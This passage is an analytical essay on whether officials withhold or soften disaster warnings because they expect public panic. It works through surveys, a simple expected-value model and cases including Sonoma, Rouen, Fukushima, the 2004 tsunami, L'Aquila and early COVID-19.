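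A simpler motive has better support. Officials don't want people to blame them for causing fear. During the SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization advised travellers to avoid Toronto, and Canadian officials attacked the organization for hurting tourism. Memos and meeting notes could show whether such criticism influenced a later decision. But an official who fears criticism may not expect panic at all, even if she later gives panic as her reason.

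Sandman and Lanard also notice that the same officials can complain of apathy and fear panic. Before the anthrax attacks, terrorism experts insisted the country was badly unprepared. Once the anthrax letters arrived and alarmed people, officials assured the public that everything was under control. This could mean officials have no settled view of how people behave and simply worry about whatever they see. But someone could reasonably think that people neglect familiar dangers and overreact to new ones, so the change of tone doesn't prove that officials were inconsistent.

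### A mistake officials share with the public

In the Israeli survey, officials believed in panic about as much as the public did, and in Japan they believed in it slightly less. We therefore don't need an explanation that applies only to officials, such as a desire for authority or the strain of managing a crisis. The simplest explanation, which doesn't require bad faith or hidden feelings, is that officials grow up with the belief like everyone else and their work rarely shows them clearly that it is false.

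If so, good training should weaken the belief. The improvement Fischer and Drain found fits this, but the Israeli results do not. In the Israeli survey, 65 percent of people who had trained for disasters in the previous five years agreed with at least 13 misconceptions, compared with 60 percent of those who had not. However, the survey did not record what the training covered, and some courses may teach the myth. Trainees who spend a day controlling volunteers told to scream and push will probably expect the public to do the same.

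A better test would randomly assign responders to their usual course or to one that included research on how people behave in disasters, then question both groups some months later. If the second group stopped expecting panic, ignorance would look like the main cause. If their organisations still planned for panic, Tierney's explanation would look stronger.

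## How the expectation of panic changes a warning

An official who expects panic can delay a warning, soften its wording, add reassurance, or share it only with people she trusts to stay calm. Officials also do these things for reasons unrelated to panic, so some of the examples below show that a warning was softened but not why.

### Ways of softening a warning

Late one Sunday in October 2017, wildfires moved quickly towards suburbs in Sonoma County, California, while residents slept. The county's emergency staff could have sent a loud alert to every mobile phone in the county, but chose instead to ring landlines in the evacuation zones and message the relatively few residents who had signed up for notices. Zachary Hamill, one of the officials responsible, defended the choice in Petaluma360's *Sonoma County's emergency alerts face scrutiny in wake of deadly wildfires*. He said that many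 of the mobile alert's half a million recipients would not have read the whole message and would have thought it was an order to leave. The fires killed 44 people across several counties. According to Claims Journal's *California Agency Says County Officials Lacked Solid Wildfire Alert Plan* (2018), many residents heard about the fires from neighbours or relatives, not from officials.

Sirens came hours late during a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen, France, in September 2019. The first report came at 2:39 am. Pierre-André Durand, the prefect who represented the French state in the region and ran the response, sounded two of his 31 sirens at 7:51 am. As he testified in the Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information sur l'incendie d'un site industriel à Rouen* (2019), his staff had been issuing tweets and press statements since 4:50 am, but these could only help people who were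 already awake.

The head of Lubrizol described the same fire in milder words, calling it a "chimney fire", but French senators later classed it as a major catastrophe, according to Paris-Normandie's *Lubrizol : le sénat tonne contre la «cacophonie gouvernementale»* (2020). *Incendie de Lubrizol. Suivi sanitaire, prévention des risques* (2020) reports that the senators also accused the government of trying harder to reassure people than to inform them.

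Reassurance can be more dangerous than silence, because it can stop people from looking out for themselves. David Leal smelled smoke at his home in Sonoma County at about 11:30 pm and rang a fire dispatcher, who told him there was no need to worry unless he saw flames. He looked outside, saw none and went to bed. A gust of wind woke him at 2 am, and he found his neighbours packing their car. The dispatcher may not have known how far the fire had spread.

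Officials can also withhold information from the public. *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) cites the journalist Amanda Ripley's account of how the US Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted information about preparing for chemical and biological attacks for fear that the public would panic.

Staff code words do the same thing on a smaller scale. In some British buildings, staff know that a loudspeaker call for "Inspector Sands" means there may be a fire, while everyone else hears only a name. This is sensible for the minute or two it takes to rule out a false alarm. But if the fire is real, the audience has lost time that the staff could use to prepare.

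### How much depends on the guess

Suppose that a levee protecting a town may fail tonight. Let *p* be the chance that it fails and *L* the number of lives a warning would save if it does. Let *q* be the official's guess at the chance that a warning causes panic, and *H* the number of deaths the panic would cause. Leaving other costs aside, she should warn the town if

*pL* > *qH*

The left side is the expected number of lives the warning saves, and the right side is the expected number of deaths it causes. She should therefore warn as long as *q* is below *pL*/*H*.

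Suppose a levee has a 0.1 chance of failing, a warning would save 200 people if it did, and a panic would kill 100. The warning saves 20 lives from the flood on average, so the threshold for *q* is 0.2. Two officials have this same forecast and care equally about the people living behind the levee. One puts the chance of panic at 0.3 and expects a warning to cause 30 deaths, so she says nothing. The other puts it at 0.01 and expects one death, so she warns the town.

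Her guess about panic matters most when the disaster is unlikely. If the chance of failure were 0.5, the threshold would be 1, and she should warn people unless she was certain they would panic. If the chance of failure were 0.01, any guess above 0.02 would keep her silent. She also has to guess *H*, and if she pictures a stampede from a disaster film, she may exaggerate both *H* and the chance of panic. If each is ten times too high, she overestimates the expected harm from panic a hundredfold.

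Softening a warning to avoid panic may cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the original warning would save 200 people if it did. A softer warning that persuades only half as many people to leave would save 100, which means 10 more deaths on average. If a panic would kill 100 people, the softer wording has to cut the chance of panic by at least 10 percentage points to make up for those deaths, which is impossible if the chance was only 1 percent to begin with.

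Few officials do this arithmetic, and they usually have more options than issuing one particular warning or none. An official might reduce the chance of panic without playing down the danger, for example by telling people which roads are open. The model is still useful because it separates a dispute about facts (how likely panic is) from a dispute about values (how many deaths from panic an official should risk to prevent deaths from the flood).

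### Why waiting makes panic likelier

The official who guesses 0.3 will probably put off her decision until she sees whether the levee gets worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of this is one in five. If it does get worse, the chance of failure will be 0.5 by morning; otherwise, the danger will have passed. People will have less time to leave by then, so a warning in the morning would save only 80 of them.

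She estimates that a warning tonight would save 20 lives but cause 30 deaths, a net loss of 10. If the levee has got worse by morning, a warning then would save 40 lives and still cause 30 deaths, so waiting looks better to her.

But suppose that the true chance of panic tonight is 0.01, because people have hours to leave along open roads. By morning, water has covered one road and traffic on the other is barely moving. People are most likely to panic when they fear that they are about to be trapped, so the chance of panic has risen to the 0.3 she guessed. A warning tonight would have saved 19 lives on balance. Waiting saves an average of two, because she gains 10 lives only one time in five. The delay therefore means 17 fewer lives saved on average, but if people do panic in the morning, she will probably conclude that she was right to be careful.

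Officials don't always need to warn people immediately. If a flood is still hours away and everyone in a town can walk to high ground in ten minutes, an official can wait an hour for a better forecast at little risk and might avoid a false alarm. Waiting is dangerous when people need most of the remaining time to get away.

### Do people who expect panic favour secrecy?

The model shows how a belief in panic could lead to silence. Only the survey by Drury, Novelli and Stott has directly tested whether it does so in practice. They questioned 448 people in Britain: 115 police officers, 120 football stewards, 46 civilian safety professionals (such as emergency planners and coastguards), 78 students and 89 other members of the public. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

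| Average rating | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass panic happens in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
| Experts alone should control the response | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.70 |

The team combined 18 statements into a single measure of belief in mass panic and compared it with support for restricting information. People who believed more strongly in panic tended to be more willing to restrict information. Belief in panic accounted for 19 percent of the variation in that willingness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. We would expect a person whose belief is one standard deviation stronger than another's to rate restriction about 0.6 of a point higher on the seven-point scale.

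That is a substantial relationship for an opinion survey, but every group on average opposed restricting information. The police, who had no settled view on whether mass panic happens, opposed it most strongly. Apparently, most people who believe in panic don't think officials should therefore withhold information from the public.

In the 2024 Israeli survey, by contrast, 62 percent of the first responders agreed that giving minimal information reduces panic. The two results are compatible, because someone can think that secrecy keeps people calm and still think it is wrong or does more harm than good.

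The British survey also can't show that belief in panic causes support for secrecy. The team analysed all five groups together, so training could explain part of the relationship. Police officers and safety professionals have more training than stewards, and they were less inclined to believe in panic or to restrict information. The students don't fit this explanation well, because they believed in panic almost as much as the stewards but were more opposed to restricting information.

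The measure of support for restriction was also weak. People's answers to its two statements correlated at only 0.31, so the statements may have been about somewhat different things. A noisy measure like this usually makes a relationship look smaller than it is. But some of the statements about what officials should do mentioned panic, which would make the relationship look larger. The example Drury and colleagues give is about using force, so this may not have affected the result for information.

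Their survey suggests that belief in panic may influence who gets to take part in a response more than what the public hears. All five groups agreed that experts alone should control the response, and people who believed in panic agreed more strongly. But the same respondents also thought that survivors could organise their own escape.

Drury and colleagues themselves raise a more serious problem. A questionnaire records which beliefs people agree with, but we don't know whether they use those beliefs when deciding about a warning. Officials may even decide first and mention panic afterwards to justify the decision. In that case, their belief in panic, though real, would not have changed any warning.

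### A review and six interviews

The weaknesses of the survey by Drury, Novelli and Stott matter more because no other study in a 2026 review tested whether people who believe in disaster myths prefer different responses. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, by Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, searched for work on how these myths affect responders' decisions. It examined 859 sources and kept 21: 13 conceptual papers, six qualitative studies, one quantitative study and one mixed-methods study. Fourteen of the 21 discussed panic, but none tested whether responders who don't believe the myths behave differently.

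The review nevertheless concludes that myths significantly influence decisions, and that bad decisions result more from assumptions based on myths than from the nature of a disaster. The evidence is much too weak for these conclusions, because most of the sources only argue that the influence exists or describe disasters in which myths seemed to affect decisions. They may be right, but the 13 conceptual papers repeat a plausible claim without independently testing it.

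The team's choice of sources also makes the claim hard to refute. A source qualified only if it discussed how myths influence decisions. A case study of officials who warned people promptly and never mentioned panic would not have qualified, so we can't tell from the 21 sources how often a belief in panic changes a warning. The team also excluded studies of politicians and senior administrators who are not directly involved in emergency response, although they sometimes decide what the public hears.

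The review is more useful for its account of how a belief could indirectly affect a warning. Planners who expect panic may write a procedure that tells staff to use a code word or to clear every announcement with headquarters. Instructors then teach the procedure, and staff practise it in exercises. Years later, a duty officer who doesn't expect panic may delay a warning because she is following the plan. A survey of her beliefs or an interview about her motives would miss the planners' influence.

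Hinata, Rohde and Templeton (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Information*, interviewed three firefighters and three paramedics in the UK, all men, about how they decide what to tell people. The responders wanted to give the public enough information to keep them calm but not so much that it would overwhelm them. One firefighter described looking for a line between telling people that everything was all right and giving them too much information. A paramedic said that once the first phase of an incident was over, he explained what would happen next and then did not really take questions.

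Hinata and colleagues write that many of the responders feared that too much information could lead to panic or confusion, but none of the interviewees they quote mentions panic. Those interviewees worried about rumours, confidentiality, and families learning upsetting news from social media. One paramedic said that anything he tells a bystander is online within about ten minutes. The researchers may have heard more about panic than they quoted, but on the published evidence these responders had several other reasons to say less.

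Concern about how the public will behave can also lead responders to say more. Another firefighter said that people who get no information will make it up, so his service has to release something to stop them.

The interviews covered routine emergencies such as fires and medical incidents, and six volunteers can't represent all British responders, let alone officials facing a major disaster. The survey, the review and the interviews together make it plausible that expecting panic leads some people to withhold information, but none of them shows that it changed a particular warning.

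Researchers could test whether expecting panic changes warnings by putting emergency managers through a simulated disaster and randomly assigning some of them to read accurate research on panic beforehand. If those managers sent earlier and blunter warnings than the others, that would be good evidence that it does. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with politicians, who face different pressures.

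### Other reasons for saying little

The levee model leaves out the cost of a false alarm. Let *F* be how bad the official considers it to warn people and have nothing happen, measured in lives so that we can compare it with the other terms. She now warns the town if

*pL* > *qH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

With the earlier figures, a warning saves 20 lives on average. Suppose the official is certain that nobody will panic, so *q* is zero, but treats a false alarm as being as bad as 25 deaths. There is a 0.9 chance that the levee holds, so the expected harm from a false alarm is equivalent to 22.5 deaths. That is more than the 20 lives saved, so she stays silent, and her silence looks the same as that of an official who expects panic. No official would admit to valuing a false alarm this way, but she may act as if she does when she expects to lose her job over one or fears that people will ignore her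 next warning.

Many people who run warning systems fear that false alarms will make the public underreact. Mark Ghilarducci, who used to direct California's emergency services, says officials must consider whether they send so many alerts that people stop taking them seriously.

Officials also worry about blame. In September 2026, the Lithuanian outlet Diena.lt's *Kaip informuoti apie grėsmes taip, kad žmonės jų nepradėtų ignoruoti?* described how institutions are accused of causing panic if they warn too early or too often, and of hiding information if they warn too late. An official who says afterwards that she "didn't want to cause panic" may mean that she feared newspapers would accuse her of causing it.

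Officials may also have reasons to withhold a warning that don't depend on expecting panic. A city's lawyers may advise the mayor not to confirm that a factory is leaking until engineers are sure, in case the owner sues. The mayor of a seaside resort may keep quiet about a polluted beach in July because a warning could empty the hotels. A minister may want to avoid bad news before an election, or avoid admitting that an earlier decision was wrong.

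Sometimes officials don't know enough to warn anyone. The state's review of the Sonoma fires found that in the early hours the county lacked reliable and timely information about the fire's size and direction, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *More than 60 deaths in fires, floods expose weaknesses* (2018). An official in this position may say she didn't want to alarm people, when the more basic problem is that she had little to tell them.

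Rules can also prevent or delay a warning. KQED reports that in Sonoma County, only law enforcement could order people to leave their homes. The state fire agency recommended evacuations to dispatchers, who then had to get approval from the Sheriff's Department. This kind of requirement can take up valuable minutes even if everyone involved wants to warn people immediately.

### The alert before the Eaton fire

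On 7 January 2025, before the Eaton fire started, officials in Los Angeles County considered alerting people in the foothills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials considered warning Altadena before Eaton fire, but no alert was sent*. Nick Vaquero, an associate director in the county's Office of Emergency Management, was working beside National Weather Service staff who were describing increasingly dangerous winds. At 4:31 pm he texted his boss, Kevin McGowan, to ask whether he wanted to discuss alerts for the area along Interstate 210. McGowan didn't reply to the text. Vaquero says that he raised the idea again about an hour later and that it was dismissed.

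The fire broke out less than two hours after the text. Residents of west Altadena received no emergency alert until 3:30 the next morning, about nine hours after the fire started. Eighteen of the fire's 19 victims died in west Altadena.

The county cites a rule as its reason, though a reader who knows the literature on the panic myth might suspect that it was afraid of frightening people. It says it reserves phone alerts for a "specific life-safety incident requiring an immediate protective action", and that high winds did not meet this standard. It also says an early alert could have caused "confusion and non-compliance", because the same people might soon receive another telling them to evacuate. The concern about non-compliance is that people would do too little.

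The rule had a sensible purpose. An alert that tells people to be careful in the wind, without telling them what to do, might achieve little and make them less likely to read the next one. The county also points out that the weather service and the news media had been warning of dangerous fire conditions for days. But Ghilarducci had sent such an alert to much of Southern California in 2017, when fires were already burning across the state and night was approaching, and he still thinks he was right. The alert Vaquero suggested could have reached people before they went to bed and before phone towers failed, although he admits it is hard to say whether it would have saved lives.

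The rule explains only why the county sent no alert before the fire. Once flames threatened homes, the fire met the county's own threshold for an alert, so the delay until 3:30 am needs a different explanation. State and local investigators have been looking for one.

### Three questions about a missing warning

Since so many motives can produce the same silence, we need a consistent way of deciding when to attribute it to fear of panic. The attribution test consists of three questions:

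1. Did the official have the information when she decided what to say?
2. Does a record from the time, or later testimony, name fear of panic as a reason?
3. Would her other motives have been enough to produce the same decision?

Fear of panic probably explains an official's decision to withhold information she had if a record or witness mentions panic and her other motives would not have been enough by themselves. Without that record or testimony, attributing her silence to fear of panic is only a guess. If her other motives would have been enough, fear of panic may have contributed, but we can't conclude that it changed the warning.

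Minutes of a meeting are better evidence of an official's reasons than her testimony at an inquiry a year later, when she has had time to think of a more acceptable explanation. We also need to know whether by "panic" she meant mass panic or only traffic jams.

It is usually hardest to establish whether an official would have withheld the warning anyway for other reasons, because nobody can observe the same decision made without the fear of panic. It helps to find officials who faced the same pressures but didn't expect panic, and see whether they warned people. It also helps to look at the official's other decisions. If she regularly issues warnings that could embarrass the government or hurt tourism, concern about those effects probably doesn't explain why she withheld this one.

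The test will miss some cases. Officials who think panic is obviously likely may never write down that they expect it. If a planner built the expectation into a procedure long ago, we would have to ask the three questions about the planner, not the duty officer who followed the procedure.

The Eaton alert does not meet the test. Officials had the forecast, but fear of panic is not among the reported reasons for their decision, and the rule about alerts would have been enough to explain it.

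The Rouen fire is a closer case. Durand learned of it at about 3:45 am and soon understood that it was major. Within days, according to 76actu's *Gestion de la catastrophe Lubrizol* (2019), an official standing beside him said that sirens in the middle of the night would have caused a panic. A month after the fire, Durand told the parliamentary inquiry that one reason for not sounding all the sirens was the risk of "panic movements". So the answers to the first two questions are yes.

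But Durand had other reasons. People were asleep indoors, which he thought was the safest place for them. A siren is supposed to tell people to stay inside and listen to the radio, but in his view it makes them go out. Cars could then have blocked the roads that firefighters needed, and callers could have jammed the emergency lines. IRMa Grenoble, a major-hazards institute, explains more simply that it did not seem useful to wake residents in the middle of the night to ask them to stay indoors. These reasons would probably have been enough to delay the sirens even if nobody had mentioned panic.

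The delay may also have mattered less than it seems. The fire killed nobody, and in a survey that IRMa Grenoble describes, nearly 80 percent of respondents already knew about it when the sirens sounded, most often from friends and relatives. Durand thinks the decision was wrong for Petit-Quevilly, the town next to the plant, where people could see the fire for hours before they heard a siren at breakfast time. He wants a system that can send a message to every phone in a chosen area, so that people learn what to do and not only that something is wrong.

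Sonoma County officials knew that fires were burning but did not have a clear idea of where they were heading. HeraldNet reported at the time that the officials had decided against a mass alert partly because it could panic people. Petaluma360 likewise attributes a concern about "chaos and panic" to Hamill, but that phrase is the reporter's, and the article quotes Hamill only on people across the county leaving unnecessarily. His superior, Christopher Helgren, told the Los Angeles Times that he feared mass evacuations would block narrow roads that firefighters needed.

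Fear of blocked roads would have been enough to stop the alert. Hamill also believed that phone alerts couldn't target an area smaller than a county and had room for only about 90 characters, leaving little space to explain who should leave and who should stay. He may have been wrong about what the alerts could do, since Courthouse News reports that the state's review found the county understood its alert systems poorly. The evidence from Sonoma supports the claim that officials withhold warnings because they expect people to overreact, but it doesn't establish that the county's officials expected panic.

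## Warnings withheld or softened for fear of panic

Prosecutors, parliaments and reporters investigate a disaster much more thoroughly when many people have died or a whole country has been frightened, so the best records of officials' motives come from a few notorious failures. The record from Fukushima is especially detailed and covers three separate decisions that people often treat as one cover-up.

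### Fukushima: the radiation forecasts

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-east Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The government had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where radioactive material would drift. The power failure cut off the data it needed on how much the plant was releasing, so its operators assumed a tiny standard release and ran the model every hour. The results showed which way the wind would carry the radioactive material, but not how large a dose to expect.

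The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations later compared these forecasts with the evacuations. During the first two nights the wind blew mostly out to sea. On the afternoon of 15 March it turned inland, towards the west and north-west, and stayed that way until about 2 am. The mayor of Namie had decided that morning to move residents to Nihonmatsu, and many people from Minamisoma were leaving for Iitate and Kawamata. The committee thinks those who set off around 3 pm probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive plume. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) concludes that the forecasts could have helped people choose a better time or direction.

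On 15 March, journalists asked the science ministry, which was responsible for SPEEDI, for the predictions. Staff then briefed the minister and his two deputies on a more frightening calculation, which assumed that the plant had released all its radioactive material at once. It showed highly radioactive clouds moving over the region that the tsunami had just devastated. The ministry published nothing. The Japan Times (2012) reported that, according to an internal memo dated 19 March, senior officials had decided that the forecasts "could by no means be released to the public". A ministry official said the memo was inaccurate, and the committee found that the briefing had ended without a firm decision.

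On 23 March the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, published one set of results. By mid-April officials had nearly agreed to withhold the calculations based on assumed releases, because they thought these would confuse people. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, overruled them on 25 April and ordered that everything be published.

On 2 May, Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, explained the delay. "We wanted to avoid creating a panic," he said, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. Kan Suzuki, one of the ministry's two deputies, denied that anyone had assumed a total release, but said that publishing such an estimate could have panicked the public.

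Despite these statements, fear of panic doesn't explain why people fled in the wrong direction. The evacuees who drove into the plume left on 15 March, and the ministry only began to discuss publication that day. The committee found that until then, none of the organisations that received the hourly forecasts had considered publishing them or using them to plan evacuations, because they thought the model was useless without data from the plant. The committee's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) adds that there is no evidence that anyone from the science ministry was at the headquarters where ministers chose the evacuation zones. The prefecture also had forecasts, but its staff threw most of them away. Its governor told a parliamentary commission that his overwhelmed staff had overlooked them among other documents, according to *Fukushima governor apologizes for radiation forecast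 fiasco*.

Fear of panic could explain some of the delay in releasing SPEEDI's radiation forecasts after 15 March. The delay mattered because the government did not review its evacuation order until 11 April. But there are rival explanations. On 16 March the science ministry decided that the safety commission should take over SPEEDI, and the commission did not understand that it had taken over. According to *Anger in Japan Over Withheld Radiation Forecasts*, Toshiso Kosako, an adviser to the prime minister, blamed officials who did not want to be held responsible for costly evacuations if the estimates proved wrong. Seiki Soramoto, a lawmaker and former nuclear engineer, told Bellona (2011) that the prime minister's office did not understand the data and found it easier to announce nothing.

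The committee also withdrew one piece of evidence that fear of panic was a motive. Its interim report said that somebody at the 15 March briefing had warned that publication would cause "unnecessary confusion". The committee deleted this from its findings after other people who were there effectively denied it.

The ministry's treatment of American data is also evidence against a general policy of secrecy. US aircraft had mapped the radioactive contamination, and the ministry received the maps on 20 March. The next day it asked the Americans to publish them, which they did. But the government failed to use the maps to protect people, and Edano apologised for this in 2012.

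The harm from this is uncertain. In late March officials checked children's thyroids for radiation in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate, and found no readings above the screening level. People probably received radiation they could have avoided, but these tests do not show large doses.

The delay in releasing the forecasts is hard to attribute to fear of panic. The ministry had the forecasts, and Hosono did cite panic as a concern, but confusion over responsibility and fear of blame would have been enough to delay their release. An article by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution suggests that "elite panic" contributed to the failure, but a mistaken belief about what the model could do is a simpler explanation for the first four days.

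### Fukushima: the word "meltdown"

On 12 March Koichiro Nakamura, a senior official at Japan's nuclear regulator, told reporters that a core meltdown was possible in one reactor. The prime minister's office had not heard this and asked the regulator to report such things to it first. The regulator's head went further and decided to get the office's consent for all press announcements. The plant's owner, TEPCO, did the same from the next day. The Independent reports that the regulator replaced the spokesman who had mentioned a meltdown. At a press conference on 14 March, another spokesman would not rule out a meltdown, and a colleague interrupted to say he didn't think things had gone that far.

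For two months, TEPCO spoke only of "core damage". Its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent of the fuel, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff who followed the manual could have identified a meltdown within three days. In 2016 three lawyers commissioned by TEPCO found that its president, Masataka Shimizu, had told his deputy not to use the word "meltdown", and the company apologised (TEPCO, 2016).

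The lawyers thought it highly likely that the government had put pressure on Shimizu. According to The Japan Times (2016), they found that someone in the government was unhappy because TEPCO had released a photograph of an exploded reactor building without telling ministers first. A former official denied applying any pressure. A later investigation involving Niigata Prefecture, where TEPCO has another plant, gave a very different account of Shimizu's instruction.

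This was clearly a softened warning, because TEPCO knew that the damage was worse than its words implied. But the lawyers' explanation concerns who controlled the announcements. Somebody may also have worried that "meltdown" would terrify people, but that is only a guess without a record or a witness.

The government's other common phrase, that radiation had "no immediate effect on the human body", was similarly unclear. The committee pointed out that it could mean there was nothing to worry about, or that the harm would come later. Officials could choose such a phrase to keep people calm, or because they did not know which meaning was true.

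### Fukushima: the worst-case scenario

On 22 March the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, to work out how bad the accident could get. Kondo delivered a 15-page report three days later. In his worst case, another explosion would drive the workers away and the pools of used fuel would fail. Authorities might then have to evacuate everyone within 170 kilometres and help people leave from as far away as 250 kilometres, an area that includes Tokyo.

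Hosono went through the proposed countermeasures but did not publish the document. The news agency Kyodo later reported that the few officials who saw it had discussed keeping its existence secret because it was "so shocking". According to Common Dreams (2012), which relays Kyodo's report, they treated the document as Kondo's personal paper so that they could deny it existed. Even when the Associated Press obtained a copy in January 2012, officials insisted that publication would have caused a panic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese officials kept nuclear report on evacuations secret* (2012).

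The worst case never happened, so apparently nobody died because of the secrecy. Kondo defended the secrecy by saying there would have been a week or two to widen the evacuation zone, the Daily Herald reports. The Investigation Committee declined to condemn it because the scenario was improbable. But the committee thought the government could have published the document with a thorough explanation of its assumptions.

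Officials reasonably worried about overreaction. If one in ten of the 30 million people around Tokyo had left at once, three million people on the roads could have held up supplies and rescue workers heading north. But Kondo's argument about having a week or two holds only if somebody had planned where tens of millions of people would go, and local governments could not plan for a scenario they had never seen.

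Fear of panic is better supported as the motive for this decision than for the other two. The prime minister's office had the document, and officials said they withheld it to prevent panic. What it described was improbable, which was a decent reason not to publish it but a poor one for denying that it existed. The main weakness in the evidence for this motive is that officials gave their explanation only after the leak. The government also kept no minutes of its crisis meetings, so we can't check what they said at the time. They may have been more afraid of looking as if they had lost control of the plant than of causing panic.

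### The 2004 tsunami and the Thai forecasters

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off the Indonesian island of Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, more than 5,000 of them in Thailand. In most places no official with the power to warn people knew it was coming.

Thailand's meteorological department knew about the earthquake by 8:10 am, about an hour before the first waves, and discussed whether the sea might become dangerous, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Tsunami Risk Communication* (Sandman and Lanard, 2005). It issued no national warning that morning, although it had handed out pamphlets about tsunamis around the southern resorts several years earlier.

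According to the Financial Times, the department feared that if it issued a warning and no wave came, people would accuse it of spreading panic and hurting tourism. Sumalee Prachuab, one of its seismologists, told the newspaper that it was very hard to know which undersea earthquakes would cause a tsunami, and that if the department warned of a possible one, "people will panic very much". An unnamed source in the department told the Bangkok newspaper The Nation that it was high season, the hotels were nearly full, and an unnecessary evacuation would have damaged business and perhaps finished the department.

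Sandman and Lanard conclude that fear of panic was a major reason for the silence, though they accept that fear of embarrassment and job loss also played a part. They are right that Sumalee's remark is unusually good evidence, because she gave her name, spoke within three days, and described how she expected the public to behave. The evidence about tourism comes from an anonymous source, but it is more specific about the decision itself. Concern for tourism is also a more plausible reason for treating a false alarm as a disaster, because the harm from a ruined season would last much longer than an afternoon of panic on a beach.

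Fear for tourism and fear of panic are hard to separate as motives, because the department feared both panic and being accused of causing it. The evidence seems to slightly favor tourism as the decisive reason, though forecasters also seem to have sincerely feared panic.

The forecasters had another reason to hesitate. They first estimated the earthquake's magnitude at about 8.1, when it was at least 9.1, so they thought it had released roughly a thirtieth of its actual energy. A smaller earthquake near Sumatra two years earlier had caused no tsunami in Thailand. They had information about a possible danger but no tsunami forecast to withhold.

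Uncertainty was still a weak excuse for not issuing a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such earthquake in 50 causes a deadly tsunami, and that a radio warning would save 1,000 people when one does. Each warning would then save 20 lives on average, and the 49 false alarms out of 50 would make some tourists miss a morning on the beach. Sandman and Lanard also answer the objection that nobody could have organised an evacuation in an hour. They cite Tilly Smith, a ten-year-old who told her mother that the water looked wrong. Her mother and the hotel staff got everyone on their beach to higher ground.

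Three days after the tsunami of 26 December, the Indian government warned of a second one that never came. Tens of thousands of people fled, with some jostling and a few traffic accidents. Newspapers reported a panic, which may have reassured forecasters who had stayed silent about the first tsunami.

### L'Aquila: a meeting to calm people down

Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a stronger one struck on 30 March 2009. A technician named Giampaolo Giuliani claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, and his warnings had frightened people in the area. Seismologists did not accept his method.

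Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection agency, responded by calling the country's leading earthquake experts to L'Aquila. Police were tapping his phone in an unrelated investigation and recorded him explaining the plan to a regional official on 30 March. He described the meeting as mainly a media operation, meant to reassure people and silence alarmists. He had already decided the experts would say that many small shocks were better than none because they released energy. In the same call he criticised a regional statement that no more shocks were expected, saying that one should never promise this.

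The experts met for about an hour the next day and agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes. Enzo Boschi, one of the experts, said that a large one was unlikely in the short term but that he could not rule it out. The public heard a more comforting message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, who had told a television interviewer shortly before the meeting that scientists saw no danger and regarded the release of energy as favourable. When the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a local one.

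A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 am on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila had a custom of spending the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Two noticeable shocks occurred in the hours before the earthquake, but relatives testified that some of the victims had stayed indoors that night because of what they had heard from officials.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about reassurances given to the public before the earthquake, although many newspapers abroad reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict it. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths, reducing his sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November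 2015. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

Nobody had a forecast for officials in L'Aquila to hide, but the officials kept from residents how uncertain the danger was. If, for example, the tremors had raised the chance of a destructive earthquake that week from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, evacuating the whole city would have been hard to justify. But a family in an old stone house who had just felt a strong shock could have slept in the car with very little trouble. Families who believed that the tremors were making them safer had no reason to take even that precaution.

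The recorded call is the best evidence in any of these cases that a wish to calm people shaped a message before the experts had met. It is weaker evidence of a fear of panic, because Bertolaso wanted people to stop being alarmed but does not seem to have described them trampling one another or fleeing in terror. Correcting Giuliani was also a legitimate reason to speak publicly, and it could explain why officials said that nobody can predict earthquakes, but not why De Bernardinis said there was no danger.

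### COVID-19: Washington

On 7 February 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward, who was recording their interviews with Trump's knowledge, that the new coronavirus spread through the air and was deadlier than severe flu. But on 26 February he said publicly that the country's 15 cases would soon be down to almost none. On 19 March, after declaring a national emergency, he told Woodward that he had always wanted to play the virus down. "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic," he said.

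When Woodward released the recordings that September, Trump did not dispute them. He said a leader should show confidence and that he had not wanted people to be frightened. By then nearly 200,000 Americans had died. Nobody can say how many would have lived if the president had been blunter in February, because the country also lacked working tests and many governors and mayors were slow to act.

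Trump chose the message himself and explained why within weeks, to someone he knew was recording him. Historians rarely get such good evidence of motive. It is less clear what he meant by "panic". On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warned that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. Share prices fell, and American newspapers reported that Trump complained to his health secretary that Messonnier had scared the markets. He may have been thinking of investors, or of shoppers clearing the shelves, which was a real possibility that March but is not mass panic.

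Trump also had other strong motives. He was running for re-election on the state of the economy, and bad news about the virus threatened both. A president with no fear of panic might well have said the same things. Trump's case therefore easily passes the first two questions of the attribution test but probably fails the third.

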